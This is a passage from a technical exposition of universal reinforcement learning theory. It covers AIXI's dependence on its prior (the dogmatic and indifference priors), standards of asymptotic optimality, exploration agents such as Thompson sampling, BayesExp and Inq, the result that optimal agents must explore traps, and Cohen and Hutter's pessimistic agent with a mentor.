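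Orseau called this the "good enough effect". It is more general than the failure at p = 0.05, which a higher p would have prevented. The proof works for every prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments, so no choice of positive weights prevents the effect. Lattimore and Hutter found the result surprising, because people usually assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

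The theorem may still be a less serious problem than it sounds. Someone who has tried a lever many times and lost each time has good reason to leave it alone. Orseau proved that in some environment this is a mistake for AIXI, but not that the environment is likely. Genewein and colleagues present the same behaviour as a strength, because AIXI explores only when it expects the results to be useful and stops when it is certain enough, whereas some agents get a bonus for anything new. They claim only that no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, and accept that other agents may do better in particular environments.

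Orseau's theorem is compatible with that claim. But under the claim, which environments matter depends on the prior, and each universal machine defines a different prior. Leike and Hutter therefore asked how badly AIXI could behave if someone chose the machine carelessly or maliciously.

### The indifference prior

The first construction applies to an agent with a finite lifetime, which cares only about its first m rewards. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The construction alters the universal machine so that it reads m extra bits at the start of every program, one for each step, and swaps the two actions at every step where the bit is 1. For each program that rewards action 0 at some step, there is now an equally long program that rewards action 1 instead. What the agent learns at one step doesn't help at the next, because the next step has its own bit. All policies therefore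 have the same expected value, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

This machine is easy to dismiss because none of its programs is shorter than m bits. An agent that lives for a million steps needs a machine that adds a million bits to every program, and if the agent's lifetime grows, the designer has to build a new machine. The machine also weakens the guarantee for a system that only predicts, because the bound on its mistakes is the length of the shortest correct program, which is now at least m bits.

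### The dogmatic prior

The second construction needs only a tiny change to the machine. It starts from any universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π and any small number ε. The designer adds extra weight to one environment, ρ, which works as follows:

- As long as the agent has always acted as π would, ρ gives every observation and reward the same probability as ξ does.
- From the first action that π would not take, ρ gives a reward of 0 at every step, forever.

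AIXI's list of hypotheses already includes ρ, because a program can approximate ξ from below and check each action against π. The new mixture is

ξ′ = 1/(1 + ε) × ρ + ε/(1 + ε) × ξ

Leike and Hutter write the weights as 1/2 and ε/2, which are in the same ratio. Every computable environment keeps at least ε/(1 + ε) of its old weight, so ξ′ is still a universal mixture, and an agent that maximises value under it is still an AIXI agent. With ε = 0.01, ρ has weight 0.9901 and ξ has weight 0.0099.

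While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture give the same probability to everything it observes. Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same number at each step, so the ratio never changes, and after a million steps ρ still has about 99% of the weight. The agent still learns other things, since ξ updates in the usual way and ρ copies its predictions.

Now compare the agent's two options at any point. If it departs from π,

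value of departing ≤ 0.9901 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099

If it stays with π, ρ and ξ agree about the rewards, so

value of following π = V(π, ξ)

As long as the agent expects π to earn more than 0.01, the only optimal action is the one π prescribes.

For example, let π be "always pull the first lever". Suppose that, under ξ alone, the second lever gives a reward of 1 forever with probability 0.9, so an agent using ξ would pull it at once. Under ξ′ that pull is worth less than 0.01, while the first lever is worth 0.5. The agent would stay with the first lever even if it gave only 0.02. As with the jammed levers, making the agent more patient wouldn't make it explore.

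### Why seven bits matter so much

Call the original machine good and the altered one bad. The bad machine can run any program for the good one if a short prefix tells it to switch. For ε = 0.01 a prefix of 7 bits is enough, because 2⁻⁷ is about 0.008, which is less than the weight of 0.0099 that ξ keeps. Smaller values of ε make the agent more stubborn and cost only a few more bits:

| ε | Permanent weight of ρ | Most that departing can be worth | Bits needed to switch machines |
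|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 |
| One in a million | 0.999999 | One in a million | 20 |

Using ξ′ instead of ξ hardly matters for a predictor, which by the loss bound would lose at most 7 more bits over an infinite future. If the predictor ever saw someone depart from π and receive a reward, that one observation would refute ρ. The agent never makes that observation, because the possibility of ρ deters it from departing from π. In the lever example, the same 7 bits make it lose half of the available reward at every step. This is why AIXI has no counterpart of the invariance theorem.

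The policy π can be almost anything. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the weight. With finitely many actions, observations and rewards, there are finitely many histories of that length, and after each of them π has a positive value under ξ. If the designer chooses ε below the smallest of these values, the agent follows π for 44 steps whatever happens, so its value in every environment is within 0.01 of π's. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the designer can make it follow π to the end.

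For every computable policy, however foolish, some version of AIXI performs almost exactly as that policy does. One participant in the discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post on the 2020 theorem about curiosity, points out that almost every policy is optimal for some universal prior. The participant concludes that one can't say in advance how much a Bayesian agent will explore, because "it all depends on its prior".

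### Bad guesses and bad arms

Leike and Hutter use the dogmatic prior to answer several questions about AIXI's reliability, including whether it predicts well when it has to act on its predictions. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each correct guess at the next digit of a computable sequence and 0 for each wrong guess. Let π be a policy that guesses every third digit correctly and the others wrongly. With γ = 0.9, the value of π never falls below 0.29. If ε is small enough, an AIXI that is dogmatic about π will therefore guess only one digit in three correctly, while an agent that tossed a coin would get half right.

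On-policy convergence means that this agent learns to predict its own rewards. At two steps out of three, it is almost sure that its guess will earn nothing. It still guesses wrongly because it believes that a correct guess would end all its future rewards.

In a bandit problem, the same construction can make AIXI keep playing any slot machine with a positive average payout, however good the others are. In a world with many states, it can keep AIXI repeating any loop that earns a little reward. The same can be done to any Bayesian agent if its hypotheses include permanent punishments and someone else can choose the prior weights.

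### Is AIXI still the most intelligent agent?

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence in 2007. They understood intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and defined the score of a policy as

Υ(π) = the sum of w(ν) × V(π, ν) over all environments ν

where w is a universal prior. This sum equals V(π, ξ), so the AIXI that uses the same prior has the highest possible score by definition.

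The same agent can score near the minimum under a different prior. Suppose some version of AIXI takes a as its first action, and an environment gives reward 0 forever if the first action is a and reward 1 forever otherwise. Weighting this environment by 0.99 and an ordinary universal mixture by 0.01 produces another universal prior. Under this prior, that AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.99.

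One can also keep the measure fixed and change the agent. For any ε > 0, some computable policy scores within ε of the minimum, because it can follow a memorised list of terrible actions until discounting makes the rest unimportant. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy scores nearly as low. Conversely, for any computable policy there is a universal prior under which it scores within ε of the maximum, so even doing nothing can be almost the most intelligent policy, as Leike and Hutter point out.

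Despite these proofs, people can still use the score to compare two agents if they have good reason to accept the machine it is based on, much as they compare investments under an agreed set of forecasts. But the comparison then depends on those reasons, and AIXI's top score is no evidence that its prior is good.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, so although this property doesn't depend on the prior, it gives no objective reason to prefer AIXI.

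The proof that every policy π is Pareto optimal is by contradiction. Suppose a rival policy does at least as well as π in every environment and better in one. The two policies must then act differently after some history that both can reach. Some environment reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and reward 0 forever if it takes any other. π does better than its rival there, which is a contradiction. This environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program only needs to contain one finite history and one action. Even an agent that always pulls the worse lever is therefore Pareto optimal, since some environment rewards it for doing so.

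Hutter once wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Leike concludes that no non-trivial, objective optimality result for AIXI remains, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the prior. According to the 2015 paper, AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

### Where the dogma breaks down

A dogmatic agent follows π only while it expects π to earn more than ε. If the first lever stops giving rewards, the agent's expectations fall, and once they no longer exceed ε, it may try the second lever. A supervisor could therefore get the agent to explore by withholding all reward, but this may be hard in practice. At ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, which takes 40 bits, the agent keeps following π as long as it sees slightly more than a one-in-a-trillion chance that full rewards will return permanently.

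An agent that cares only about its next reward can also escape in prediction tasks. Whenever π is about to guess wrongly, the agent expects almost no reward from following it, so it deviates from π. If it then earns a reward, it has refuted ρ and is free of the dogma.

The agent's total number of mistakes is also limited. Let w be the prior weight of the true environment. Whenever the agent guesses wrongly, the hypotheses that predicted the guess would succeed had a combined weight of at least w, or the agent would have made the other guess. The mistake rules out those hypotheses, which removes at least w from the total weight. The total starts at no more than 1, so the agent can make at most 1/w mistakes. The bad machine in the example divides w by about 100, so the limit is about 100 times higher but still finite.

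This escape depends on a wrong guess revealing the right answer. With the levers, shortsightedness makes the problem worse, because an agent that cares only about its next reward won't try the second lever unless p exceeds 0.5, even if a bad pull does no lasting harm.

A more substantial exception is worlds where no mistake is permanent. In a *Markov decision process*, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The process is *ergodic* if, roughly, the agent always comes back to where it was, whatever it does. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in ergodic processes with finitely many states, provided that its prior contains only such processes and that it looks further and further ahead as it ages.

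The first condition excludes ρ, because the agent can never recover from a permanent punishment. The second deals with long but temporary punishments. Suppose the agent loses all reward for 100 steps after a departure, and then everything returns to normal. At γ = 0.9, those 100 steps carry more than 99.99% of the total discount weight, so the threat works almost as well as a permanent one. At γ = 0.999 they carry about 10%, and at γ = 0.9999 about 1%. As the agent's horizon grows, the reward it loses by exploring the whole world from scratch becomes a negligible share of the total.

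Leike stresses that both conditions are necessary. With a fixed horizon, a dogmatic prior can stop the agent from exploring even in ergodic processes. AIXI fails the first condition, ergodicity, whatever its horizon, because a universal prior includes every computable world with traps.

### Does anything rule such priors out?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, reduced the problem to two possible worlds, Heaven and Hell. In both, the agent earns a small reward ε whenever it outputs 0. In Heaven it earns 1 whenever it outputs 1, but in Hell, outputting 1 even once means that it never earns anything again. The expected reward per step is therefore ε for always outputting 0, and the probability of Heaven for always outputting 1. If ε is 0.01 and Hell's program is 7 bits shorter than Heaven's, the universal prior makes Hell 128 times as probable. Outputting 1 then has an expected reward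 of only 1/129, or about 0.008, so the agent outputs 0 forever, whichever world it is in.

The agent treats Hell as 128 times as likely as Heaven because someone chose a machine on which Hell's program is short, not because of anything about the world. Its caution might be reasonable if those odds were accurate, since few people would then want to run the test. But the same caution prevents the agent from finding evidence either way.

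The more common reply is that such machines are unnatural, and that nobody would use one unless they wanted to cause trouble. This is probably true of the extreme cases. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural, and hope that these examples will guide the search for better ones. But the reply is hard to turn into a rule, especially since nobody has found a mathematically natural machine.

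The rule suggested earlier, that short interpreters must link a machine to a reference machine in both directions, does little to exclude the dogmatic machine. The dogmatic machine needs only 7 bits to simulate the reference machine. In the other direction, the interpreter must describe the reference machine, π and ε, and this description is short when π is a simple policy like "always pull the first lever". The shortest known programs for the Game of Life differ by as much as 720 bits between existing languages, so a limit on interpreter length strict enough to exclude the dogmatic machine might well exclude ordinary languages too.

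Even a difference of zero bits can matter to a computable agent. Leike describes a *Gödel prior* aimed at AIXI*tl*, which runs only programs that it can prove never overestimate their own value. The prior uses a universal machine altered to spend part of each step searching for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic. If the machine finds one, it outputs an impossibly high value. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the altered machine gives the same outputs as the original. But by Gödel's theorem, arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. AIXI*tl* therefore can't prove that any program is safe from the impossible value, so its list of approved programs stays empty and it never acts.

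Another candidate rule is to use a symmetric prior, which Legg and Joel Veness suggested. Under such a prior, an agent that acts at random has an intelligence score of exactly 1/2. One way to get this is to give every environment the same weight as a twin in which each reward r becomes 1 − r. The twin of ρ gives a reward of 1 forever after a departure, so departing would have a value of about 0.5, and the simple version of the dogma would fail.

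Symmetry does not rule out a slightly more complicated version, in which the environment punishes departures from "always pull the first lever" if the agent's first reward was above 0.5 and rewards them if it was below. Inverting the rewards leaves this environment unchanged, so a symmetric prior can give it any weight below 1. An agent whose first reward is 0.8 is then as dogmatic as before.

On an ordinary machine, a program that punishes departures from π is probably about as long as one that rewards them, since the two differ mainly in whether they print 0 or 1 at the end. But a one-bit difference in length can make the agent explore too little or explore dangerously. Suppose these are the only two hypotheses and π earns 0.5. If the punishing program is one bit shorter, the agent gives the reward a probability of 1/3, which is below 0.5, so it never departs. If the rewarding program is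 one bit shorter, the probability is 2/3, so the agent departs immediately and loses everything if the punishing hypothesis is true. The definition of a universal prior does not determine which program is shorter.

A designer could go further and remove every hypothesis that contains a permanent punishment. Together with a growing horizon, this would protect the agent much as the ergodic exception does. But the prior would no longer be universal, and the agent couldn't believe that any action, such as walking off a cliff, does permanent harm. The real world contains traps, so an agent has to take some threats of permanent loss seriously before it has any evidence for them. Requiring that every computable environment get some weight doesn't determine which threats those should be.

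## Does making the agent explore more solve the problem?

A dogmatic prior stops an agent from testing whether the actions it believes are disastrous really are. One remedy is to keep the prior but make the agent explore even when its beliefs suggest that exploring isn't worthwhile. Researchers have designed several such agents since 2011. Some of them provably end up acting as well as possible in every computable environment, but in a world with traps, the exploration this requires can lead the agent into one.

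### Two standards of success

Let gap(t) be how far the value of the agent's policy, from step t onwards, falls short of the best possible value in the true environment. Lattimore and Hutter's strong standard of asymptotic optimality requires gap(t) to tend to 0 with probability one in every environment of a class. Their weak standard requires this only of the average of gap(t) over time.

For example, suppose the first lever always gives 0.5, the second always gives 0, and γ = 0.9. An agent that pulls the second lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a gap of at least 0.05 at each of those steps, so it doesn't meet the strong standard. But these pulls become increasingly rare, with only 20 in the first million steps, so the agent's average gap tends to 0 and it meets the weak standard in this environment.

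Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent with a deterministic policy is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, assuming that a program can compute the discount weights. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history. The lever example shows why no such agent is strongly optimal. Every pull of the bad lever opens a gap of at least 0.05, so a strongly optimal agent has to stop pulling it after some step T. As in Orseau's argument about AIXI, if the lever starts to give 1 after T, the agent never finds out, and its gap stays at 0.5. But this version of the argument applies to every deterministic agent, Bayesian or not.

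The weak standard is also hard to meet. No computable deterministic policy meets it, because an environment could compute the agent's next action and reward only the other actions. If the agent's patience grows in proportion to its age, no deterministic policy meets it, computable or not. At step t, such an agent might have to pull a lever t times in a row to unlock a reward, and checking for this repeatedly would take up a fixed share of its life.

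Weak optimality is possible with an ordinary discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter's agent goes through a list of deterministic environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step n, it also has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log n steps. It takes only about a hundred random actions in the first million steps, so the average loss from exploring tends to 0. But the bursts never stop and keep getting longer, so if some sequence of actions would expose a serious error in the agent's model, the agent will eventually try it.

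### Optimism

An optimist acts on the most favourable hypothesis that the evidence still allows. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) begin with a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent picks the environment in which it could achieve the highest value and follows the best policy for that environment. If an observation contradicts the chosen environment, the agent removes it and picks the most favourable of the rest. In the two-lever example, an optimist with p = 0.05 pulls the second lever immediately, because its choice depends only on which hypotheses are possible, not on how probable they are.

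This agent eventually becomes exactly optimal. It can rule out only finitely many environments, so at some point it settles on one that its observations never contradict. It then gets all the reward that this environment predicts, and no other remaining environment, including the true one, offers more.

The agent also makes a limited number of mistakes, because they happen only shortly before a contradiction. In their 2015 article, Sunehag and Hutter prove that with N environments, the agent's gap exceeds ε on at most

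(N − 1) × ln(1/ε) ÷ (1 − γ)

steps. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this allows about 46 bad steps for each wrong environment. If the world has 20 unknown yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible environments, and the limit is 48 million steps. But if the agent can reject separate laws, each of which predicts one feature, it has only 40 laws to consider and the limit falls to about 920 steps.

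AIXI's list of hypotheses is infinite, and observations may never flatly contradict a random environment. The 2015 article deals with this by giving the agent a finite set of mixtures, for example one for each of several universal machines that seem natural. At every step, the agent chooses

π° = the policy π with the highest value V(π, ξ) under any mixture ξ in the set

The agent's gap tends to 0 under two assumptions. Every mixture must give the true environment positive weight, and at every late enough step, at least one mixture's estimate of the best achievable value must be no lower than the true optimum. On-policy convergence then ensures that all the mixtures' estimates of the value of the agent's policy approach its true value. Since the agent follows the highest estimate, and that estimate is at least the true optimum, the policy's true value must also approach the optimum.

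Universal priors satisfy the first assumption automatically, but the second is harder to satisfy. If one mixture in the set is dogmatic and another gives the second lever a 0.9 chance of paying, the agent will try that lever. But if the lever starts to pay only after many failures, all the mixtures may give it too low an expected reward by then, and the theorem no longer applies.

A designer can make a prior more optimistic. In one of Sunehag and Hutter's examples, an agent stands at the end of a row of six squares. Its own square gives a reward of 0, the next four give −1, and the last gives either +1 or −1. Unless the agent is very patient, it never walks to the far end to find out which. It will if the designer adds a third hypothesis, in which the last square gives an enormous reward, but the designer has then chosen a hypothesis for its effect on behaviour rather than because it is likely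 to be true.

The optimist also ignores danger. If a bad second lever would permanently jam both levers, the optimist with p = 0.05 still pulls it, despite assigning a 95% probability to losing everything.

### Following one hypothesis at a time

Thompson sampling makes the amount of exploration depend on the agent's probabilities. Thompson proposed it for bandits in 1933, and *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extended it to any countable class of environments. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment until only a small share of the discount weight remains, and then draws again. That share shrinks over time, so the agent follows each policy for longer.

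With p = 0.05, the agent draws the hypothesis that the second lever is good about once in 20 draws. If each period lasts 44 steps, it waits about 840 steps on average before trying the lever. A dogmatic prior only makes the wait longer. If the dogmatic environment has 99% of the weight and the hypotheses in which the second lever is good have about 0.9%, the agent needs about 110 draws, or roughly 5,000 steps.

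Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap tends to 0 in every environment in the class. A hypothesis that wrongly implies some other policy would do better keeps its weight until the agent tests that policy, so the agent keeps having a chance to draw that hypothesis and eventually does. This kind of optimality still allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the probability of making one at any given step tends to 0.

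Thompson sampling doesn't meet the strong standard. Suppose there may be a reward two steps off the agent's usual path. If the agent draws a hypothesis that puts a reward there, it acts on that hypothesis for the whole period. If there is no reward, it would do better to turn back after the first step, but it carries on. With γ = 0.9, this leaves it at least 0.045 short of the optimal value, and it makes the same mistake infinitely often.

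Thompson sampling can also explore wastefully. Suppose there are 1,001 levers, of which the first gives a reward of 0.99, one unknown lever gives 1 and the rest give 0. A Bayesian agent with γ = 0.9 pulls only the first lever, and over 1,000 steps it loses about 10 units of reward compared with an agent that knows the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 500 units.

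### Exploring for information

A *knowledge-seeking agent*, which Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter described in 2013, ignores rewards and chooses the actions from which it expects to learn most. It measures learning by how much its probabilities change:

information gain = the sum of w′(ν) × log₂(w′(ν) ÷ w(ν)) over all environments ν

where w(ν) is the probability of ν before the observation and w′(ν) is its probability afterwards. For the agent with p = 0.05, discovering that the second lever is good would yield 4.32 bits, and discovering that it is bad would yield 0.07 bits. The expected gain is therefore 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.07, or about 0.29 bits. The known lever yields nothing, so the agent pulls the second one. After that it has nothing left to learn and no reason to prefer either lever, even if one pays twice as much as the other.

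Lattimore's BayesExp normally maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. When it expects to learn more than a certain threshold, it acts as a knowledge-seeking agent for long enough to cover most of its discount weight. The threshold falls over time, but if the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so these periods become rare. BayesExp is weakly optimal even in random environments if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

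Sunehag and Hutter call BayesExp irrational because an agent that explores only for information may study options that can't be the best. If one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, the first is more uncertain, but the agent has no practical reason to investigate it. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a measure of exploration that takes rewards into account, and uses it to derive a necessary and sufficient condition for asymptotic optimality.

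### How Inq meets the strong standard

Until 2019, nobody knew whether any agent could be strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) proved in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that an agent called Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner) can be.

At each step, Inq considers *expeditions* of every length m. An expedition is the m-step plan from which Inq expects to learn most, and it may have begun at the current step or up to m − 1 steps earlier. Inq takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

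the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × the expedition's expected information gain

where η is a constant. Otherwise it maximises expected reward. The upper limits are 1/2 for the one-step expedition, 1/12 for each of the two two-step expeditions, and so on, so the probabilities never add up to more than 1.

An example adapted from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* shows how Inq differs from AIXI. An agent chooses between two levers, with γ = 0.9. The first lever gives a reward of 0.5. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the second lever never gives a reward. It divides the rest among hypotheses in which the second lever starts to give 1 at step 0, 1, 2 and so on, with weight 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) for step i.

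| Step of the last failed pull | Probability that the lever will ever pay | Upper limit on the value of another pull | Upper limit on the expected information from another pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.492 | 0.39 bits |
| 100 | 0.0097 | 0.455 | 0.079 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.451 | 0.011 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.450 | 0.0015 bits |

If the lever fails at step 10, an agent that maximises expected value never pulls it again, because another pull is worth less than the 0.5 it can get from the first lever. With η = 1, Inq's one-step expeditions still make it pull the lever with a probability of up to 0.39, then 0.079, and so on down the last column. This probability and the reward lost to exploring both tend to 0, but Inq never stops exploring for good, so it will find out if the lever ever starts to give reward.

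Inq can meet the strong standard because it is allowed to act at random. A deterministic agent either pulls the lever at a given step or doesn't, and it loses 0.05 each time it pulls a bad one. If an agent instead pulls the lever with probability 1/t at step t, its expected loss per step shrinks towards 0, yet it makes about 14 pulls on average in the first million steps and infinitely many in total. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem doesn't cover such agents.

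The proof that Inq is optimal also relies on the fact that Inq can gain only a finite amount of information. Inq's prior is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1 + ε)) for some small ε > 0, which gives it finite entropy. If some expeditions kept offering more than a fixed amount of information, Inq would complete infinitely many of them and learn an infinite amount, which the finite entropy rules out. The information available from expeditions therefore tends to 0, Inq's predictions become accurate for every course of action, and the policy that looks best to it becomes nearly optimal.

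Cohen and colleagues assume that Inq's horizon is bounded, as it is with an ordinary discount factor. They suspect that without this assumption no agent can be strongly optimal. They also describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, though Leike and colleagues had left open whether it is.

The theorem doesn't establish how long any of this takes. Inq decides afresh at every step whether to continue an expedition. For a three-step expedition, the probability that it does so is at most 1/36 at each step, so Inq completes the expedition this way at most once in 46,656 attempts. With the full class of computable environments, Inq is also uncomputable, like every strongly optimal agent.

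### Tests in small grids

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter compared AIXI and several related agents in *gridworlds*, small mazes of square cells that the agent can only partly observe. They released their code, which Cohen and colleagues used to test Inq against BayesExp and Thompson sampling.

In that test, one cell contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent was in it. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and planned six steps ahead, simulating 600 futures for each decision. Cohen and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. All three agents performed about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp still performed about equally well, but Thompson sampling did worse. Cohen and colleagues think Thompson sampling did worse because it often drew a hypothesis that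 put the dispenser more than six moves away. Its planner then found no reward within reach, so it moved at random, while the other two headed for cells they hadn't visited.

These experiments showed that simplified versions of the agents work in tiny worlds. The grids had no traps, so exploration could delay the agents but couldn't permanently harm their prospects.

### Why an optimal agent must try everything

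*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, also by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, asks what happens to these agents in more dangerous worlds. Its main theorem concerns events that stay *accessible*. An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting into some recognisable situation from which a fixed plan would bring the event about within a set number of steps, with at least some fixed probability. If the agent is strongly optimal and the true environment meets one condition, then with probability one,

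every event either happens or becomes inaccessible

The condition is the *No Heaven assumption*, which requires that the agent's value in the true environment not approach 1, the maximum. The agent can still receive the highest reward infinitely often, but not at nearly every step over its whole horizon.

To see how the proof works, suppose that pressing a certain button destroys the agent with probability 1%, and that the agent presses it seven times, survives, and never presses it again. Some computable environment is identical to the true one until the eighth press, but then gives a reward of 1 forever, so the agent's history fits both equally well. In this second environment, the agent could have a value of 1 at any time by pressing the button again. By the No Heaven assumption, its actual value stays below 1, so the gap between its value and the best achievable value never closes. A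 strongly optimal agent must close this gap in every computable environment, so it has to press the button an eighth time. By the same argument, it must then press a ninth time, and so on without end.

The probability of surviving 1,000 presses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and it tends to 0 as the number of presses grows. The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses access to the button and every other means of destroying itself. The paper calls such an agent incapacitated, because an agent in the ordinary world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer harm itself.

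The proof applies to every event, so it doesn't depend on how one defines destruction. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, which may also avoid an event if opportunities for it become rare enough. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even in environments that violate the No Heaven assumption.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether people could fly if they jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. The child thought flying was unlikely and never tried it, but was bothered that they might be missing something wonderful.

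The paper also reports a gridworld test with traps. Each cell of a 10 × 10 grid had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. Over 20 runs, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps. An agent that left its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were did better than all three. The experiment was small and had an unusually high density of traps, so it illustrates the theorem, but we can't infer from it how quickly such agents would come to harm in other environments.

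### Optimal in a trap

An agent that has ruined itself can still be asymptotically optimal, because the gap compares it with the best policy from its current position. If an agent jams both levers at the first step, every policy has value 0 from the second step on, so the gap is 0 and the agent is optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this when they introduced the two standards. Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality "has to be taken with a grain of salt", and add that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap in case there is treasure inside.

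One alternative is to measure *regret*, the total reward an agent has lost since it started compared with the best policy it could have followed. A fall into a trap then counts against the agent forever. Leike and colleagues prove that the average regret per step of Thompson sampling tends to 0, but they have to assume that the environment is recoverable. Roughly, an environment is recoverable if an agent that switches to the best policy can always regain almost all of the value it could have had, however badly it acted before. They also assume that the agent's horizon doesn't grow too fast.

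Without recoverability, no agent can guarantee low regret. In Hutter's example, one of two actions leads to the highest reward forever and the other to the lowest. The agent cannot know which is which before it acts, so either choice leads to the lowest reward forever in one of the two possible worlds.

### Is asymptotic optimality the wrong goal?

Several of the researchers who proved these theorems doubt that anyone should want an asymptotically optimal agent. Lattimore and Hutter point out that people care more in practice about an agent's near-term behavior, and suggest looking for a weaker standard. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* concludes that AIXI's habit of giving up exploration looks reasonable given the dangers of continuing to explore.

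This reply is largely convincing. The agent has to press the button an eighth time only because asymptotic optimality requires success in every computable environment, including one in which the eighth press leads to heaven. Nothing in the agent's experience suggests that this environment is real, and a sensible prior would give it very little weight. But the requirement applies however small the weight is, so an absurd hypothesis can force the agent to act just as a plausible one can.

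But giving up asymptotic optimality means losing an objective objection to a dogmatic agent, which Pareto optimality and the Legg–Hutter intelligence score failed to provide. Asymptotic optimality rules out an agent that accepts half of the available reward forever. Without it, whether the agent has explored enough depends on the prior again. According to the same paper, every known guarantee for general environments that is stronger than matching some benchmark, such as a mentor's performance, also dooms the agent.

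One could keep the standard but apply it to a smaller class of environments that contains no hidden heavens. For example, an optimistic agent with a finite list of environments eventually stops changing its mind and doesn't have to try everything. But whoever writes the list then decides which dangerous actions the agent will test, which is much the same task as choosing a prior.

Exploring more therefore doesn't remove the dilemma of a lever that might jam everything. It makes the agent more likely to discover a better lever, but also more likely to ruin itself.

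Sunehag and Hutter suggest a compromise in which the agent first rules out every action that would lead to disaster in some environment on its list, then chooses optimistically among the rest. In Hutter's example, this rules out both actions. A universal class contains, for every action, an environment in which that action leads to disaster, so the agent would have no actions left to choose from.

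## Can a pessimistic prior keep exploration within safe bounds?

Every action leads to disaster in some computable world, so an agent that rules out all such actions cannot act. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, made this caution workable with two changes. Their agent considers only the worlds it finds reasonably probable, and when its prospects look poor, it can let a mentor (a trusted person or policy) choose the next action.

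### Judging plans by the worst probable world

At each step, the agent ranks its hypotheses about the environment by posterior probability. It goes down the list until the hypotheses it has collected cover more than a fraction β of the total, and ignores the rest. It then follows

π^β = the policy π whose lowest value V(π, ν), over the collected hypotheses ν, is highest

This reverses the rule of Sunehag and Hutter's optimist.

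Suppose the first lever gives a reward of 0.5. The agent assigns probability 0.95 to the hypothesis that the second lever always gives a reward of 1, and 0.05 to the hypothesis that pulling it jams both levers for good. An ordinary Bayesian agent pulls the second lever, because its expected reward of 0.95 is more than 0.5. A pessimist with β = 0.9 does the same, because the good hypothesis alone has a probability above 0.9. A pessimist with β = 0.96 must also consider the bad hypothesis, under which pulling the second lever is worth 0, so it stays with the first. The parameter β sets how improbable a danger must be before the agent disregards it. Cohen and Hutter don't set β to 1, and they cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

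To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world from its posterior and one guess about the mentor's policy from a second posterior. It then calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, such as a number drawn between 0 and 2, the mentor chooses the action. In the lever example with β = 0.96, suppose the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to favour either lever. With probability 0.95 × 0.5, it draws the good world and a mentor who pulls the second lever. The mentor's value is then 0.5 higher than the agent's worst-case value, which exceeds the margin a quarter of the time, so the agent asks with a probability of about 12%. The agent also asks whenever its worst-case value is 0, because every plan then looks potentially disastrous.

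### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's real policy, and that true rewards never fall below some small positive number. They prove that, with probability one, the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor for help tends to 0. The theorems give no bound on how long this takes.

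The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, for an average of 0.75. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half of the time whatever the value of β, so raising β doesn't simply turn it into an imitator.

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be an environment that is identical until E happens and gives reward 0 forever afterwards. Then

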